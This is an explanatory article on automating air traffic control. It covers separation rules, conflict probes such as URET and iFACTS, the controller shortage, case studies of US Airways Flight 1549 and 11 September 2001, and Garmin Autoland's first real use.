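# Automating air traffic control: rare situations, full automation and tools that warn controllers

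## What air traffic controllers do and which parts are already automated

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding, in the air and on the ground at airports, and keeps traffic moving in good order. Licensed controllers watch aircraft on radar displays or through tower windows, and instruct pilots by radio to turn, climb, descend, change speed or wait. In the United States, most civilian controllers work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Elsewhere, they usually work for a state body or a company such as NATS in Britain.

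Computers have done parts of air traffic control for decades, and engineers disagree about what they should do next. Under full automation, software would decide on instructions and issue them without a controller approving each one. Under decision support, software would inform, warn or suggest, and a controller would still make the decisions. The usual objection to full automation concerns rare situations that nobody has written a rule for, such as when an engine fails, a pilot stops answering or a computer supplies false data. How strong that objection is depends partly on what controllers do on an ordinary day and how much of it computers already do.

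### One flight and its controllers

An airliner flying from Chicago to Seattle passes through a chain of controllers, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes in *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025). In the airport tower, one controller directs the aircraft along the taxiways and another clears it to take off. Both work largely by eye. Once the aircraft is airborne, the tower passes it to approach control, which Americans call a TRACON (terminal radar approach control). This is usually a dark room full of radar screens, where controllers handle arrivals and departures around one or more airports. As the flight climbs away, a controller at an en route centre takes over. The FAA runs 21 of these centres, and each divides its airspace into sectors handled by one controller or a small team. The flight crosses many sectors in several centres before passing to Seattle's approach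 control and then its tower.

One controller is responsible for a flight at any moment. At each sector boundary, software passes the flight's details to the next controller's screen, that controller accepts them, and the pilot changes radio frequency. Sectors range from a few cubic miles around the busiest airports to more than 30,000 cubic miles at high altitude, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* (2025). Pilots must normally follow a controller's instructions, but in an emergency a captain may do whatever safety requires.

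A controller's main job is separation, which means keeping aircraft at least a minimum distance apart, either sideways or in height. The usual minimum is 5 nautical miles (9.3 kilometres) or 1,000 feet en route, and 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) or 1,000 feet near airports. Two aircraft lose separation only when both distances are too small at once, so one jet may cross directly above another if it is at least 1,000 feet higher. Two jets approaching head-on at 480 knots each cover 5 nautical miles in about 19 seconds.

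The minima also depend on the type of facility and the quality of the radar data, as the magazine Flying explains. In 2015 the FAA extended the 3-mile minimum to some airspace up to 23,000 feet, as AIN reported in *FAA Expands Use of 3-nm Separation at Mid-Altitudes* (2015). Under the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation*, a controller who applies a reduced minimum that relies on one particular radar must start moving the aircraft further apart if either aircraft's position begins to come from another source. The same rules require extra room behind very large aircraft, because their wakes can upset the aircraft behind them. Rules like these suit software because their numbers and conditions are exact. It is harder to arrange thirty aircraft so that no pair comes near the limit in the next 15 minutes.

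### Four layers of protection

Before a flight reaches controllers, traffic managers plan hours or more ahead to keep demand within what airports and sectors can handle. This is called flow management. If a thunderstorm halves the number of landings an airport can accept, they hold departures on the ground in other cities. Software forecasts the demand, people choose the restriction, and airlines must then keep to the departure times they receive.

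Inside the sector, controllers prevent most conflicts (predicted breaches of separation) by spotting them early and making small adjustments. Two tools back them up. A conflict probe projects each flight's path and searches for conflicts up to about 20 minutes ahead. Conflict alert uses radar positions to warn of conflicts, usually about two minutes ahead. Both warn the controller, who can act or judge that no action is needed.

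The last automated safeguard, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), is on the aircraft itself. It exchanges radio signals with the equipment on nearby aircraft. About 15 to 35 seconds before a dangerously close pass, it issues an instruction to the pilots to climb or descend, and the two aircraft's units coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends. TCAS works without radar or computers on the ground. Its instructions can conflict with a controller's, as they did before a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002.

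| Layer | Look-ahead time | Who receives the output | Advice or command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow management | Hours or more | Traffic managers, then airlines | Software advises; the managers' restrictions bind |
| Conflict probe | Up to about 20 minutes | Controller | Advice |
| Conflict alert | About 2 minutes | Controller | Warning |
| TCAS | Under a minute | Pilots | Command |

Software already commands aircraft, but only in a narrow way. TCAS has only seconds to choose among a few vertical manoeuvres, and it does not account for weather, fuel or the queue for the runway. James Kuchar of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which is testing a successor, told Scientific American that TCAS is "extremely successful but also very rigid" and tends to raise false alarms when aircraft fly close together.

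### Four functions that software can take over separately

It is hard to say clearly whether air traffic control "is automated", because a machine can do one part of a task without doing the rest. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Designers can set the level of automation for each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic.

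Radar processing gathers information almost without human help, and conflict probes analyse it. The controller decides what to do and usually carries out the decision by speaking to the pilot, although some of this communication now happens by text message over a data link. TCAS automates the gathering, analysis and decision, but in most aircraft the pilot still carries out the decision. Searidge Technologies, which NATS owns, has built a system called Aimee that uses cameras to monitor the runways and checks, for instance, whether an aircraft's tail has cleared the tarmac. In its trials at Heathrow, Aimee gathers and analyses information while controllers make the decisions.

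The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) gives a finer scale for the deciding function, with ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves. At level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes within a set time. At level 10 it acts and ignores people altogether. Decision-support tools therefore stop at level 5, and full automation starts at about level 6, where the computer no longer needs a person's approval.

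The National Research Council's panel also went through controllers' tasks one by one and noted which had automated help. It found that software had largely taken over remembering and identifying, such as keeping track of an aircraft's past positions, but only assisted with planning and resolving conflicts. For en route control, the panel listed no automation in service, in development or under consideration for planning the search for a lost or overdue aircraft. The survey is nearly thirty years old and the tools have improved a great deal since, but controllers still decide how to keep aircraft apart in everyday service.

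The panel stopped there, arguing that tasks with more uncertain and risky outcomes should be less automated. Passing a flight to the next sector has a predictable result, so a computer can do it. The result of an instruction to turn is less certain, because the pilot may mishear it or be unable to comply. Later laboratory work by Kaber, Prinzel, Wright and Clamann (2002) pointed in a similar direction. They studied automation that switches on and off during a task, and found that people adapted better when it took over gathering information or carrying out actions than when it took over the thinking in between.

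Neither argument shows that a person decides better than software, and the panel's own list of human weaknesses suggests the opposite. Controllers are poor at noticing rare, unexpected events. They tend to see what they expect, and they struggle to predict how several aircraft will move in three dimensions over time. They are good at solving problems once they have good information, especially when the solution draws on knowledge from an unrelated field or on negotiation with pilots and colleagues. In a rare emergency, software may notice the problem first, but a person may have a better idea of what to do.

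Even modest automation changes how controllers work. When the FAA installed a system that let staff rearrange radio channels from a touch screen, controllers liked it, but 28 of the 58 who answered a survey said they had been surprised by a change someone elsewhere had made.

### The long tail

The long tail is the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together are common. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can be. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation, and each strikes one flight in a million. The chance that a given flight meets at least one is

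1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1%. At 44,000 flights a day over the United States, that makes some 440 flights a day.

The traffic figure comes from the FAA's *Air Traffic By the Numbers*, which gives a daily average of 44,360 flights. The FAA dates its "more than 44,000" to the 2024 fiscal year. The FAA (2026) counted more than 17 million flights in 2025, or about 46,600 a day, which raises the result to roughly 465. On the busiest day, 17 July, the result would have been nearly 570. GAO's count of more than 80,000 flights a day is higher because it includes flights under visual rules, mostly small aircraft whose pilots look out for other traffic themselves.

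The 1% figure doesn't show how often each kind of rare situation recurs. If each kind affects one flight in a million, it occurs about 17 times a year among the country's 17 million flights. Ten years of recordings would hold around 170 examples of each kind, and software could learn from them or engineers could write rules for them. An individual controller handles only a small share of that traffic and might never see most kinds. If there are instead ten million kinds, each affecting one flight in a billion, the total is still 1% of flights. But each kind would occur about once in 59 years, and ten years of recordings would contain only about 16% of them. Experience would then help very little, and the controller or software in charge would have to reason from general knowledge.

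The problem may also be smaller than the number of different kinds of trouble suggests, because many of them need the same response. A heart attack on board, smoke in the galley and a cracked windscreen all lead the controller to clear a path to a suitable airport and warn its fire crews. Controllers may therefore need only a fairly short list of useful responses, even if the possible causes are endless.

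It also matters whether a problem starts in the air or on the ground. When an aircraft loses an engine or its radio, or its pilot misreads a clearance and turns the wrong way, the controller's own equipment still works and the radar still shows where the aircraft is. When ground equipment fails, screens freeze or radios go quiet while the traffic carries on as normal at seven or eight miles a minute. A controller can fall back on a spare radio and a mental picture of the sector. Automation also needs a fallback to keep aircraft safe when it stops or meets something it cannot handle, and that fallback must not depend on the part that has failed.

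Engineers can estimate the probability of many equipment failures in advance. In a fault tree, they start from a failure, such as the loss of radar, and work backwards through everything that could cause it. If any one of several faults is enough to cause it, their probabilities roughly add. If two computers must both fail, the probabilities multiply, so two machines that are each down for one hour in 10,000 would be down together for one hour in 100 million. Multiplying them is valid only if the failures are independent, which they are not if one cause can disable both machines.

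Other situations are ones no designer imagined. The National Research Council describes how a construction worker cut the power supply to New York's approach control with a digger. It doubted that any analyst would have foreseen this, let alone put a credible probability on it, and it advised extreme caution with any single figure for a system's reliability. Scepticism about full automation rests mostly on cases like this, though the New York case doesn't fit the argument perfectly, because the power cut hit a facility staffed by human controllers.

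### Why the pressure to automate is growing

The immediate reason is a shortage of controllers. The FAA employed 13,164 at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, about 6% fewer than in 2015, while the number of flights using the system grew by about 10% between 2015 and 2024. GAO's *While Thousands Applied to Become Air Traffic Controllers, There's Still a Shortage* (2026) reports that about 2% of applicants qualify and complete the training, and that certification can take up to six years. It attributes the shortage to two government shutdowns that froze hiring, a four-month halt to training during the pandemic, and more departures than the FAA had expected. Controllers are in short supply elsewhere too.

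Estimates of the shortage of American controllers depend on the method of counting. In April 2026 Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Hiring 2,300 Air Traffic Controllers in Budget Request* (2026) put the shortage at about 3,500 fully certified controllers, with many of those in post working compulsory overtime and six-day weeks. A month later the FAA published *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026–2028*, which set a target of 12,563 controllers against about 11,000 certified, a shortage of roughly 1,500. Much of the difference arises because the FAA lowered its "availability factor", which allows for the time controllers spend on leave and in training, from 2.14 to 1.87. With the old factor, the same traffic forecast would call for about 14,400 controllers, and the shortage would be near 3,400.

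The FAA's plan also gives reason to doubt that traffic has outgrown the workforce. Traffic is still 16% below its peak in 2000, while the headcount, trainees included, is only 3% below. Controllers now spend about four hours of an eight-hour shift directing traffic, down from nearly 4.7 in 2008, and the FAA calculates that raising this to five would meet its staffing target. Overtime spending rose from $77 million in 2015 to $259 million in 2025. Local managers still draw up rosters by hand, so scheduling software that plays no part in directing aircraft could ease some of the shortage. It would help some facilities more than others, because the shortage is uneven. Flying's *Report Shows Continuing Lag in ATC Hiring* cites a National Academies finding that nearly a third of facilities were at least 10% below adequate staffing in 2024.

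Controllers also face growing traffic, and 2025 was the FAA's busiest year in more than fifteen years. The FAA forecasts that domestic airline passengers will increase from about 855 million in 2025 to 1.4 billion in 2046, though bigger aircraft will carry some of the additional passengers. It also warns that understaffed facilities may limit the number of flights in some places.

A shortage of controllers is a better argument for some kinds of automation than for others. Decision support can let a controller handle more aircraft, or the same number with less strain, but somebody still has to staff each open position. Full automation could reduce the number of people needed, but it would have to handle rare situations without them. The tools in the FAA's workforce plan support controllers: electronic versions of the paper strips controllers use to track flights, wider use of text messages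 to pilots, and simulations, some using machine learning, that test a day's traffic well in advance.

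## Emergencies without a script: US Airways Flight 1549 and 11 September 2001

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 lost both engines at low altitude over New York. On 11 September 2001, the FAA ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land. No written procedure fitted either emergency. Recordings and sworn testimony preserve much of what the controllers did, often to the second, so their actions can be examined to see which ones software could have taken. The controllers' equipment kept working throughout both emergencies, unlike in the computer failures in Britain in August 2023 and the United States in November 2026.

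### Three and a half minutes over New York

Flight 1549, an Airbus A320 with 155 people aboard, took off from LaGuardia for Charlotte. Patrick Harten, the controller handling LaGuardia's departures at New York approach control, cleared it to climb to 15,000 feet. At 15:27:11, about 2,800 feet up and 4.5 miles from the airport, the plane hit a flock of Canada geese and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reconstructed the flight in *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).

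The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, took the controls from his first officer and radioed Harten 22 seconds after the strike. Another pilot's transmission blocked the word "mayday", and Sullenberger gave his flight number as 1539. Harten understood the rest. He told Sullenberger to turn left towards LaGuardia and told the airport's tower to stop departures. He gave both instructions within about 15 seconds, according to the radio transcript in *Flight 1549*, published by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

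At 15:28:05 Harten offered runway 13, the closest. Sullenberger said he could not reach it and might end up in the Hudson River. Harten turned another airliner out of the way, then offered runway 31, and Sullenberger gave the same answer. Harten asked what he needed to land. A colleague in the tower had meanwhile offered runway 4, and Harten passed that on too. Sullenberger doubted he could reach any runway at LaGuardia and asked about Teterboro, a small airport in New Jersey.

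Harten called Teterboro at 15:29:05, and 14 seconds later its controller agreed to free runway 1. In *We Guide You Home*, his testimony to Congress, Harten (2009) explained that he chose runway 1 because Teterboro was using it for arrivals, so controllers could clear it quickly, and because the aircraft would land into the wind. He knew the airport's traffic from an earlier job on the Newark sector. But Sullenberger replied that he couldn't land there, and at 15:29:28 he said, "We're gonna be in the Hudson." Harten then offered Newark twice and got no answer. The aircraft came down on the river at 15:30:43. Everyone survived, though five people were seriously injured.

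Meanwhile, the tower could not find the aircraft. Harten had given it a wrong flight number and no position. The tower's controllers had also set their screens to label only their own traffic and that of neighbouring sectors, so the airliner's label vanished when software passed the flight's details to a sector further away. One controller, who was handling sightseeing helicopters, began selecting unlabelled dots one by one. Then the airliner passed close above a helicopter and set off a conflict alert, which forced the airliner's label back onto the screen.

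Within nine seconds, that controller was pointing out the airliner to the pilot of a second helicopter. The FAA's *Full Transcript Aircraft Accident, AWE1549* (2009) shows that he used the helicopters as lookouts from then on. He asked whether the airliner was still flying, heard that it was in the water, asked one pilot to stay nearby, and learned that the crew was putting out rafts.

Software had also kept the geese off Harten's screen. In the 20 minutes around the accident, the radar picked up 14,614 echoes that did not come from an aircraft's transponder (the radio unit that reports its identity and height). A filter classified 1,716 of them as moving like aircraft, and Harten had set his screen to show only those. If it had shown all the echoes, the flock would have been hard to pick out among thousands of others. A program that recognised flocks of birds would have helped him more than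 either setting.

### Could the aircraft have reached a runway?

In April 2009 the investigators put pilots in an Airbus simulator in Toulouse to find out whether Flight 1549 could have reached an airport. The pilots knew the engines would fail, and they turned for an airport as soon as it happened.

| Runway attempted | Usable runs | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 22 | 6 | 2 |
| LaGuardia 13 | 7 | 5 |
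| Teterboro 19 | 2 | 1 |
| All immediate turns | 15 | 8 |
| LaGuardia 13, after a 35-second delay | 1 | 0 |

The 35 seconds stood for the time a real crew needs to grasp what has happened and decide what to do. Rough arithmetic shows why this delay matters. From its highest point, the real aircraft glided for 193 seconds at an average of about 185 knots, covering roughly 10 nautical miles. Reversing course uses about 3 of them, leaving 7 to reach a runway 4.5 miles away. If the aircraft first flies on for 35 seconds, it travels nearly 2 nautical miles further out and has to fly the same distance back, leaving only about 3 for the 4.5 miles to the runway. The calculation ignores wind and the extra height lost in turns, but it matches the simulator results.

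A computer can do this calculation almost instantly for every runway in range. Harten made his first offer 54 seconds after the strike, by which time runway 13 was probably already out of reach, though a single failed run is weak evidence. Speed was the clearest benefit software could have brought to this emergency, although Patrick Arnzen, who runs a flight school, said in IT Brew's *Air traffic control isn't ideal place for AI* that air traffic control is so complex that AI cannot react quickly enough. The software would have needed to be on board or to receive engine data from the aircraft, because otherwise it would have had no information about the failure until Harten did.

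It is less clear that a computer should have chosen LaGuardia. Even with no delay, well-briefed pilots missed the runway in seven of 15 simulated runs, and a real aircraft falling short would have come down in a city. Ditching in the river was also risky. The investigators simulated that too, and in 11 of 12 usable runs the aircraft came down more steeply than its makers had assumed when certifying it for landing on water, as the real one did. The NTSB concluded that the river gave the best chance of survival. To compare the two options, a program would have needed odds for each, which nobody had in January 2009.

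### Landing 4,500 aircraft

The FAA had a procedure for hijackings in 2001. It assumed that the pilot would report the hijacking by radio or by a transponder code, and that managers would have time to pass word up to headquarters, which would ask the Pentagon for a fighter to follow the aircraft. It also assumed that the hijackers wanted to land somewhere. The staff account in the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004) called the procedure "unsuited in every respect" to what happened.

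American Airlines Flight 11 stopped answering its controller just after 8:13, and its transponder went off at 8:21. Three minutes later the controller heard a hijacker's voice on the radio. Managers at the FAA's Boston centre reported up the chain of command as the procedure required, but they also bypassed it and called the military directly. They got through at 8:37, nine minutes before the aircraft hit the World Trade Center. After a second airliner hit at 9:03, Boston stopped departures in its area and the New York centre closed its airspace.

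The FAA's Command Center in Virginia, which manages traffic flow nationally, made the decisions that covered the whole country. Ben Sliney was on his first day there as national operations manager. At 9:25 the Command Center halted all take-offs nationwide while executives at headquarters were still discussing the idea. A third airliner hit the Pentagon just before 9:38, and the Command Center learned of it from television at 9:42. Sliney then ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport.

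Sliney told the commission that the nationwide halt was "a matter of scope", an extension of the halts already in force along the East Coast. The landing order was new, and he said it came from the supervisors and specialists around him, who were "searching for something more to do". He said he believed he had the authority to give it, and Monte Belger, then the FAA's acting deputy administrator, agreed that he did.

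About 4,500 aircraft were flying at the time. The order went to the FAA's facilities without saying where each aircraft should land, and controllers at each facility found airports for the flights they were already handling. By 12:16 the sky was empty of civilian traffic apart from essential emergency flights. The landings took 151 minutes, an average of about one every two seconds, and the commission's staff recorded no incidents among them. According to the National Archives' *Shutting Down the Sky* (2021), the formal advisory suspending operations did not go out until 11:06, more than an hour after controllers had begun to carry out the order.

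People and software also failed seriously that morning. At 8:47 the transponder code of United Airlines Flight 175 changed twice, but its controller noticed only at 8:51 because he was also searching for American 11. When American Airlines Flight 77 disappeared from the Indianapolis centre's screens, radar still detected it, but the software did not display the radar data for more than eight minutes. Staff then searched to the west while the aircraft flew east, unnoticed for 36 minutes. At about 9:16 Boston asked the Command Center to warn all cockpits nationwide. The commission's staff found no sign that the Command Center's managers passed the warning on, and hijackers seized United Airlines Flight 93 at 9:28.

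### Which of these actions could software have taken?

The table gives a judgement on each action, assuming ordinary software that engineers write and test for a fixed purpose, and data links to the people and machines concerned.

| Controllers' action | Could software have done it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Flight 1549** | | |
| Turn the flight back and offer runways | Yes, and faster | Geometry, once it knows that the engines have failed |
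| Hold departures and move other traffic | Yes | Known instructions with predictable results |
| Find the unlabelled aircraft | Yes | A search of data already in the system |
| Ask what the captain needed | Partly | The question is easy to program, but the answer could be anything |
| Get Teterboro to free a runway | Partly | Simple if Teterboro's system can accept requests; otherwise it takes a conversation |
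| Use helicopter pilots as lookouts | Only if somebody had planned for it | They were there for another purpose |
| **11 September 2001** | | |
| Notice silent radios and changed transponder codes | Yes, and more reliably | Constant checking of every flight |
| Ask other pilots to look for a missing aircraft | Partly | It must ask the right pilots and understand their replies |
| Go around the chain of command to the military | Not without prior authority | The procedure sent requests through headquarters |
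| Decide to halt take-offs and clear the sky | Doubtful | It meant giving up the system's normal purpose on confused evidence |
| Find airports for 4,500 aircraft | Yes, probably better | Matching fuel, runway length and parking space is a large sum |

Flight 1549 is weaker evidence for keeping controllers than its fame suggests. Harten offered five runways at three airports, and the aircraft used none of them. Sullenberger gave up on reaching a runway, and Harten kept offering them after hearing that the aircraft would be in the Hudson. He told Congress that he could not take in the words, because he believed nobody survived a landing there. A program that could only offer runways would have done much the same. The ferries that reached the aircraft first did not depend on controllers either, since their captains saw it come down or heard from their own head of operations. But Harten's work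 would have mattered a great deal if the aircraft had turned back, and the tower controller did improvise in using the helicopters.

The landing order is the better case for human controllers, because people on the ground changed the purpose of the whole system. Carrying out the order would have been easier to automate than deciding on it. A single program tracking all 4,500 flights might have assigned them to airports better than controllers who could each see only a small part of the traffic.

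A program set to clear the sky after two hijackings could also have given the order at once, whereas Sliney gave it about 40 minutes after the second crash. But somebody would have had to think of that rule beforehand and set it so that false alarms did not ground the country. There were false alarms that morning. After American 11 had crashed, the military sent fighters towards Washington to meet it because of a report that it was still flying. Boston's managers also suspected that a Delta flight had been hijacked when it had not.

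Human controllers can also be unsure of their authority. In 2004 Sliney, by then at New York approach control, reported an unidentified aircraft heading for the city at 300 knots. The military asked whether he was requesting fighters. He did not know whether he was allowed to, and the aircraft had passed Manhattan by the time he had an answer. It turned out to be on a photography flight. Designers of automation would have to settle such questions in advance, which might be an improvement.

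### Pritchett's argument

Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer at Penn State University, uses a much smaller event to argue for human controllers. A light aircraft's instruments cannot confirm that its landing gear is down. The controller has the pilot fly low past the tower, looks at the wheels, reports that they seem to be down, and calls out the fire engines just in case. Pritchett argues that technology performs only the functions its designers planned, so it cannot depart from standard procedure as this controller did. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) had similarly concluded that unforeseen conditions would need a human operator's experience and judgement.

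Flight 1549 met conditions its checklist was not written for. Airbus had designed its checklist for losing both engines for use above 20,000 feet, because its aircraft spend most of their time there, and had not considered a low-altitude version. The crew had time for only the first of its three parts. But the checklist and the FAA's hijacking procedure were both written for people, and pilots and controllers did better than their instructions because they could set them aside.

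Whether a machine could do so depends on the machine. Pritchett is right almost by definition about ordinary software, but a program that finds the best reachable runway doesn't need information about geese. Her example is now easy to provide for with a camera on the tower and a line in the program, but the same difficulty would arise with the next odd event that nobody has described.

Systems that learn from recorded traffic loosen the limit further, since nobody has to write down each situation, but designers still choose what the system may do. A program that had learned to issue headings, heights and speeds might have steered Flight 1549 well, but it could not have telephoned Teterboro or asked a helicopter pilot to look out of the window. It would also have to train on simulations for events too rare to appear in recordings, and those simulations depend on what their builders imagine.

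General-purpose AI models, such as those behind today's chatbots, are a harder case for her argument. They take requests in ordinary language, operate other software, and deal with tasks that no designer listed. Read literally, the claim about planned functions is false for them, or true only in the empty sense that their designers planned for them to do more or less anything. A model with a voice link to pilots and nearby airports could suggest a low pass and ask a captain what he needs.

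The part of the argument that still holds concerns trust. A model that can invent a good procedure can also invent a bad one, and nobody has time to check it in an emergency lasting three and a half minutes. Regulators normally approve equipment by testing it against a list of stated functions, but nobody can list improvisations in advance. Human controllers avoid this problem mostly because the public accepts that training and experience will carry over to new events. Harten had handled 10 or 12 emergencies in ten years, but none with an aircraft that had no thrust at all. The fair comparison is between a model and a controller who are both meeting the emergency for the first time. Pritchett's point doesn't settle which would do better, and finding out would take experiments.

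### Aircraft that land themselves

Emergency automatic landing is nearly the opposite of improvising, because it uses one planned response for many different causes. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, sells a system called Autoland for small aircraft. When the system determines that the pilot can no longer fly, or when someone on board switches it on, it chooses an airport, announces by radio what it is doing, flies there, lands and stops. A self-driving car can often stop when its software is uncertain, but an aircraft has to reach a runway first, so its fallback system must be able to fly it there.

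Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, was flying from Aspen to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver with two pilots and no passengers. The aircraft dated from 1984, and its owners had added Autoland only that February, according to King Air Magazine. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that the aircraft lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet and the system switched itself on. The aircraft landed safely. Thurber's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes a Garmin statement confirming the activation, and ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reports a similar confirmation from the FAA.

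Early reports, such as AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, wrongly said that the pilot had been unable to fly. The aircraft's own radio calls had announced the same thing, according to Particle's *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*. Both pilots were conscious. They had put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged and watch it, as heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports. The software was wrong about the pilots' condition but still did the right thing, because the right response was the same whether or not they could fly. That counts against the idea that a machine must understand a rare event before it can handle it.

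It was still a fairly easy test. None of the accounts mentions engine trouble, the system picked the airport where the flight was already going, and two pilots were ready to take over. There was no decision like the one on Flight 1549, between a runway the plane might not reach and a river.

The landing also depended on people on the ground. Autoland announces where it is going and does not change its plan at controllers' request. Controllers have to keep other aircraft out of its path, clear the runway and alert the fire crews. They then have to send arrivals elsewhere, because the aircraft stays on the runway after landing. The King Air's operator thanked the airport's staff and Denver's approach controllers for this kind of help. Harten and his colleagues did the same jobs for Flight 1549, and most of these jobs are marked "yes" in the table.

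One aircraft can claim a runway in this way because other aircraft give way to it. If 4,500 aircraft had each picked the best airport for themselves on 11 September, many would have picked the same ones, and a person or system on the ground would still have had to decide the landing order.

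## Conflict probes: software that projects flights forward and warns the controller

To prevent conflicts early, controllers have to picture where each aircraft will be in ten or fifteen minutes, which is hard when several are climbing, descending or turning at once. A conflict probe computes a forecast of each flight's path, called a trajectory prediction, and compares the forecasts to find pairs of aircraft that will come too close.

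The best-documented probes are American and British. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation that works for the FAA, developed the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET). The FAA first installed it at its Indianapolis en route centre in January 1996, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control*. Its functions are now part of En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM), the main computer system at American en route centres. In Britain, NATS uses iFACTS (Interim Future Area Control Tools Support) at its Swanwick control centre. NATS had planned to introduce it in the 2008–9 low season, according to FlightGlobal's *NATS demonstrates support system that can check for potential conflicts*, but it entered service in November 2011, according to the BBC's *Why air traffic control still needs the human touch*.

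### How a probe produces a warning

A probe starts from the flight plan, which gives the airline's intended route, height and speed, and from any changes the controller has typed in since. Radar supplies the aircraft's current position and speed, weather forecasts supply the wind and temperature, and a performance table supplies typical climb and descent rates for each aircraft type. The software uses these to compute the aircraft's position and height at each moment up to 20 minutes ahead (18 in iFACTS). URET also applies local rules, such as the height at which flights must cross a particular point.

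Aircraft never follow their predicted paths exactly. *Functional Performance Assessment of the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET)* (Rozen, 2001) describes how URET draws a box around each predicted position, sized according to turns, height changes and the aircraft's navigation equipment. If radar shows the aircraft outside its box, URET computes a new trajectory.

The probe then compares the flights in pairs. With 400 aircraft in a centre's airspace there are 79,800 pairs, and the probe can drop most of them at once because their heights never overlap or their routes stay far apart. For the rest, it finds the moment of closest approach. URET shows a red alert if the predicted paths themselves come too close, and a yellow alert if only the boxes around them do.

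URET shows likely conflicts at once but delays showing unlikely ones, so that later radar data can correct a bad forecast before the controller sees it. Rozen reports that this cut nuisance alerts by about a third. Engineers also switch the probe off in areas around busy airports, where controllers change their instructions too often for a long forecast to be useful.

Controllers can also use the probe to test a change before issuing it. In URET they enter a trial plan, and the software checks the altered flight against all the others. iFACTS lets them try a new height, heading or speed in the same way, according to NATS (2015). If the change creates no new conflict, the controller gives the instruction to the pilot.

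### A worked example

Two aircraft are flying at the same height on tracks that cross at right angles. Aircraft A is 80 nautical miles from the crossing point and aircraft B is 86. Both fly at 480 knots, which is 8 miles a minute, so after t minutes A has 80 − 8t miles left to the crossing and B has 86 − 8t. By Pythagoras, the distance between them is

distance² = (80 − 8t)² + (86 − 8t)².

This is smallest when 8t = 83, after about 10.4 minutes. A is then 3 miles past the crossing and B is 3 miles short of it, so they are √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 miles apart. That is less than the 5-mile minimum, so the probe reports a conflict.

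If B flies 10 knots slower, the closest distance rises to about 5.5 miles and there is no conflict. A controller would probably want more room, and a second trial shows that slowing B by 25 knots gives about 7.4 miles. These small changes are enough because the conflict was found ten minutes early.

The example also shows the weakness of projecting a flight far ahead. Ten knots is 2% of the aircraft's speed, and a slightly wrong wind forecast could easily produce an error of that size. The probe may therefore report a conflict that would not have happened, or miss a real one.

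To estimate the effect, suppose that each aircraft's forecast speed has an independent, normally distributed error, typically 10 knots (one standard deviation). For this crossing, the typical error in the predicted passing distance is 0.8 miles five minutes ahead, 1.7 at ten and 3.3 at twenty. The table applies these errors to a pair that will actually pass 4.2 miles apart, which is a conflict, and a pair that will pass 8 miles apart, which is not.

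| Look-ahead time | Warn if predicted distance is under | Conflict gets no warning | Harmless pair gets a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 miles | 18% | 0.02% |
| 10 minutes | 5 miles | 32% | 4% |
| 20 minutes | 5 miles | 41% | 18% |
| 10 minutes | 3 miles | 77% | 0.1% |
| 10 minutes | 8 miles | 1% | 50% |

A longer look-ahead time gives forecast errors longer to grow, so more harmless pairs set off warnings. Tightening the threshold to 3 miles removes nearly all the nuisance alerts but misses most of the real conflicts, and loosening it to 8 miles does the opposite. Only a better forecast reduces both nuisance alerts and missed conflicts. In practice, missed conflicts are less of a problem than the table suggests, because a probe repeats the calculation as the aircraft approach each other and will find many of them later. But far more pairs pass 8 miles apart than 4, so warnings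 for even a small percentage of them add up to a lot of nuisance alerts.

### How accurate the probes are

Testing a probe on real traffic is difficult because controllers prevent nearly all the conflicts it is supposed to find. Rozen's team therefore measured how far aircraft strayed from URET's forecasts in two five-hour recordings, each with more than 5,000 flights, and calculated how often errors of that size would produce a wrong answer. A pair that would pass just over 5 miles apart had about a 50% chance of setting off an alert, compared with about 1% for a pair that would pass 15 miles apart. On average, an alert came nine minutes before the predicted conflict.

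Missed conflicts were rarer. Five minutes beforehand, URET had not yet predicted a conflict for about 6% of pairs that would pass exactly 5 miles apart, and one minute beforehand it had still missed 1% to 2%. For pairs on course to collide, the figures were about 0.5% and no more than 0.03%. URET was therefore least reliable in borderline cases, where an error matters least. A probe that reliably catches pairs at 4.9 miles will also flag many at 5.1, so the 50% rate just above the limit is not really a fault.

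These rates come from recordings of ordinary days, with no storm diversions and few delays on the ground. Rozen left out flights with very large forecast errors if they had been circling in a hold, flying on a military route, or affected by faulty software or data. The calculation of missed and false alerts also ignored errors in height. GAO reviewed URET in 1998 using performance data from the FAA and MITRE that it did not check independently. MITRE also had controllers report alerts they thought were false or missing, and analysed the cause of each report.

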